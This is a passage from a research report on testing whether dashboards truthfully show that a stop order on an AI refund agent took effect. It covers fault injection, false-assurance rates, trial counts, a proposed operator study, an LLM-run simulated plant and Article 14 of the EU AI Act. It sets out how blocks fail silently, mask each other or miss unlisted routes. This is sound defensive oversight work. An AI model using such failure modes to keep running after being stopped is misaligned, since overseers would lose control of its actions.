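Testers must also confirm that each fault occurred. If an order that was meant to be lost arrives, the block works and "Verified" is the right status, but a tester who didn't notice would count it as a dashboard error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) excluded trials in which the planned fault never happened, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Two of its faults, which depended on the agent calling a particular tool, occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Xu planned 500 trials of one fault on each of two computers but couldn't confirm the fault in any of them, and had to run a new set that recorded when it took effect.

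### Four measures

The most important measure is the **false-assurance rate**:

false-assurance rate = ineffective blocks shown as verified / all ineffective blocks tested

A trial counts as false assurance if "Verified" appears at any moment while the agent, a helper or the queue can still pay a refund. The earlier calculations used an illustrative 5% for the share of trials with false assurance. This share is different from the chance that a block marked "Verified" has failed.

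For lapsed blocks, the tester should separately report how long the screen wrongly showed "Verified". Even with a perfect check, the status stays wrong from the lapse until the next check, so nearly every trial would count as false assurance. With a check every 25 minutes and lapses at random moments, the wrong status would last about 12.5 minutes on average.

A dashboard that never showed "Verified" would have a perfect false-assurance rate and be useless. The second measure guards against this:

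unconfirmed share = effective blocks not shown as verified within the time limit / all effective blocks tested

Reducing one rate can raise the other. The strictest version of the software in Xu's study marked an action complete only after saving evidence of it. When faults interfered with saving, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. That version also handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

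Testers need many trials without a fault to measure the unconfirmed share in normal use. They should report trials with a broken checker separately, because "Unknown" is the correct status in those trials.

**Time to a correct status** runs from the event that makes the old status wrong until the screen shows the right one. In the lapsed-block test, the key becomes valid at 10:20:00 and the screen should show "Contradicted" at 10:30:10, 10 minutes and 10 seconds later. If the right status never appears during a 30-minute trial, the tester should record "not within 30 minutes", because leaving such trials out would remove the worst results from the average. The tester should report the slowest trials as well as the median, since a dashboard that usually takes two seconds may occasionally take an hour.

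**Coverage of enforcement points** is the share of enforcement points whose failure the dashboard's checks can detect. It is based on the security engineering ideal of complete mediation, in which, as Surapani and colleagues explain, the system can check every attempted access at the point of use. Suppose the agent and its helper each need to pass the gateway and have a valid key, while the queue needs only a key. That makes five combinations of route and enforcement point, so if the checks would detect a failure in four of them, coverage is 80%.

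Two enforcement points on the same route can mask each other's failures. If the gateway fails to carry out the order but the credential service revokes the agent's key, no refund goes out and "Refunds blocked" is true. To find out whether the dashboard would detect the gateway's failure, the tester has to leave the key valid. Even full coverage of the listed routes doesn't show whether an unlisted route is blocked.

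### How many trials are enough

Suppose a dashboard produces no false assurance in 300 trials with ineffective blocks. Its true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false assurance in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials it is:

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

| Ineffective blocks tested, with no false assurance | 95% upper bound on the rate |
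|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single false assurance in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the tester planned 300 failures but the fault occurred in only 213 of them (71%), those 213 tests would give a bound of about 1.4%.

If the rate were 1% and the other rates in the earlier example stayed the same, about 1 in 4,850 blocks marked "Verified" would have failed, instead of 1 in 970.

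This assumes the test contains the same mixture of faults as real life, which nobody can guarantee. If all 300 trials used lost orders, the result would give no assurance about stale data. Splitting the trials equally among the five faults other than lapses would give each fault 60 trials and a looser bound of about 5%. A company that wants a 1% bound for every fault needs 300 trials of each, or 1,500 in total. An automated test can run many trials in parallel, so this is less work than it sounds.

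The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester invents ten scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the dashboard handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats add little. The formula used earlier for language-model judges gives a rough idea of how much they add. With a correlation of 0.2 between repeats of the same scenario, the 300 trials are worth

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

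independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 6.6%. If the repeats always gave the same result, the 300 trials would be worth only ten, and the bound would be 26%.

Xu's results show how much it can matter whether repeated trials are treated as independent. The study ran 7,513 trials on each computer but built them from only 24 cases. In one comparison, the simplest version repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. Treating the trials as independent gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ that such a difference would arise by chance. Counting each of the 12 cases involved only once gave 0.008, or about 0.1 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Xu doesn't conclude that the difference is unreal, only that repeated trials of the same case shouldn't be counted as separate cases.

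Testers can reduce the problem by varying the agent, the amount, the time of the fault and the load on the system. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) generates its faults from a seed that depends on the task and the step, among other things. The pattern of faults therefore varies between tasks, but others can still reproduce each trial exactly.

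### A study of operators

Fault injection can show that the screen is right, but not that operators will understand it. None of the experiments on AI agents discussed so far compared status labels directly, so the following study is a proposal. It would assign people at random to one of three displays:

1. A single "Blocked" light that comes on when the operator gives the order.
2. Separate "requested" and "verified" states.
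3. The same two states, with the evidence for each confirmation and its age.

Participants should be people who supervise software or payments at work. After some practice, each would watch simulated refund agents for 90 minutes and order 40 blocks, four of which would fail. One would never reach the verified state, another would lapse 50 minutes after its last confirmation, and the display would wrongly show the other two as verified. Everyone could open the provider's ledger with one click, whichever display they had. To match real work, participants shouldn't hear about their mistakes from the researchers during the session.

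A failure rate of 10% is unrealistically high and would probably make people more watchful. At 2%, however, participants would see fewer than one failure on average, so the study would need far more people.

The study would measure:

- **Detection:** the share of failed blocks that participants report, along with the share of working blocks they wrongly report. Without the second figure, somebody who reported every block would appear to be perfect.
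- **Response time:** the time from when the evidence first becomes available, on the screen or in the ledger, until the participant pauses the payments.
- **Reliance:** the share of blocks that participants accept without opening the ledger, counted separately for requested and verified blocks.

If the labels calibrate trust, participants with the second display will check requested blocks much more often than verified ones. Those with the third should also check old confirmations more often than new ones. The two wrongly verified blocks would show whether the word "verified" makes people careless.

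The researchers should also add up the money that leaves after each order, because Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An operator might detect every failure but respond too late to recover any of the refunds.

The second and third displays differ only in the evidence and age, so any difference in results is easy to interpret. The first and second differ both in wording and in whether the software runs a check, since the single light comes on without one. A fourth group could have a "Blocked" light that comes on only after a successful check. If this group did as well as the group with two states, the check would matter more than the labels.

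A study needs about 58 people per display, or 174 for three displays, to have an 80% chance of finding a rise in detection from 50% to 75%. This estimate uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions and counts one failed block per person. Counting all four failures would add information, but less than four times as much, because a careless participant will probably miss several.

### Simulated plants run by language models

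Dashboards could also be tested on a simulated chemical plant, where testers know the true state of every valve. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes one in which language-model agents act as plant operators. It has a reactor, a distillation column, 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions. For each valve or other control, the simulator separately records what the controller requested, what the supervising agent changed, what the safety system ordered, and what the equipment did.

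These records are almost exactly what a dashboard test requires. In one fault, a hydrogen vent gradually loses the ability to open more than 20% of the way, even when the safety system correctly orders it fully open. A tester could connect a dashboard to the simulator and see whether the dashboard displays the order or the actual opening. Another fault makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, which would test whether the dashboard compares sensors.

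Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. In one set of runs with GPT-5 nano, it stopped in nine when the model's actions got only a basic check that they were possible, 11 when a second call to the same model also reviewed them, and five when a simulation predicted their effects first. Each combination ran only once, so the difference between nine and 11 means little. Still, the second call did not reduce stops in these runs, which is a good reason to measure what happens to the plant rather than how many actions a reviewer approves.

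The published experiments leave out several things that a dashboard test would need. The simulated clock stops while the agent thinks, so a slow decision has no consequences. A test of late enforcement would have to use the software's other mode, in which the clock keeps running. The safety functions read the plant's true state, whereas real ones depend on sensors that can fail. The simulation that predicts each action's effects matches the plant exactly, and no real company has a simulation that accurate.

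The experiments also involve no people. A script plays the shift operator and asks to reset the safety functions every five minutes once the faults have ended. Nothing in the experiments tries to block the agent, so a tester would have to add a stop order and ways for that order to fail. The agent can act only through a short list of permitted commands, so a tester can easily cover every route. A refund agent with helpers, queues and cached keys would be harder to test, so a good result in the plant wouldn't be enough to approve a dashboard for payments.

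### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring. A refund agent probably wouldn't be classed as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

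As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. This is broader than the earlier definition, which applies only when evidence contradicts the output. It is unclear whether the article's wording covers an operator who trusts a "Blocked" label too much, because the label may come from a separate dashboard rather than the AI system.

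Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to confirm that an interruption worked. Its phrase "verified and confirmed" applies to remote biometric identification, where two people must normally check a match before anyone acts on it. A regulator could still argue that people can't oversee a system effectively, or notice that it is malfunctioning, if the dashboard shows it as stopped while it is still running. That seems a reasonable reading, but a company could equally point out that the article requires a way to stop the system but doesn't mention displaying the result.

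The article doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

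How inspectors will test compliance is still open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. A checklist might require a stop button, and a company could meet that requirement with a button that only sends a message to the agent. An experiment would measure whether overseers notice problems and intervene correctly while monitoring the system for a set time. Experiments give much better evidence, but they are expensive, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them.

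Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For stop buttons, fault injection could fill part of the gap between them. It requires no participants, so a company could repeat it after every software update and reserve studies with operators for larger changes to the screen.
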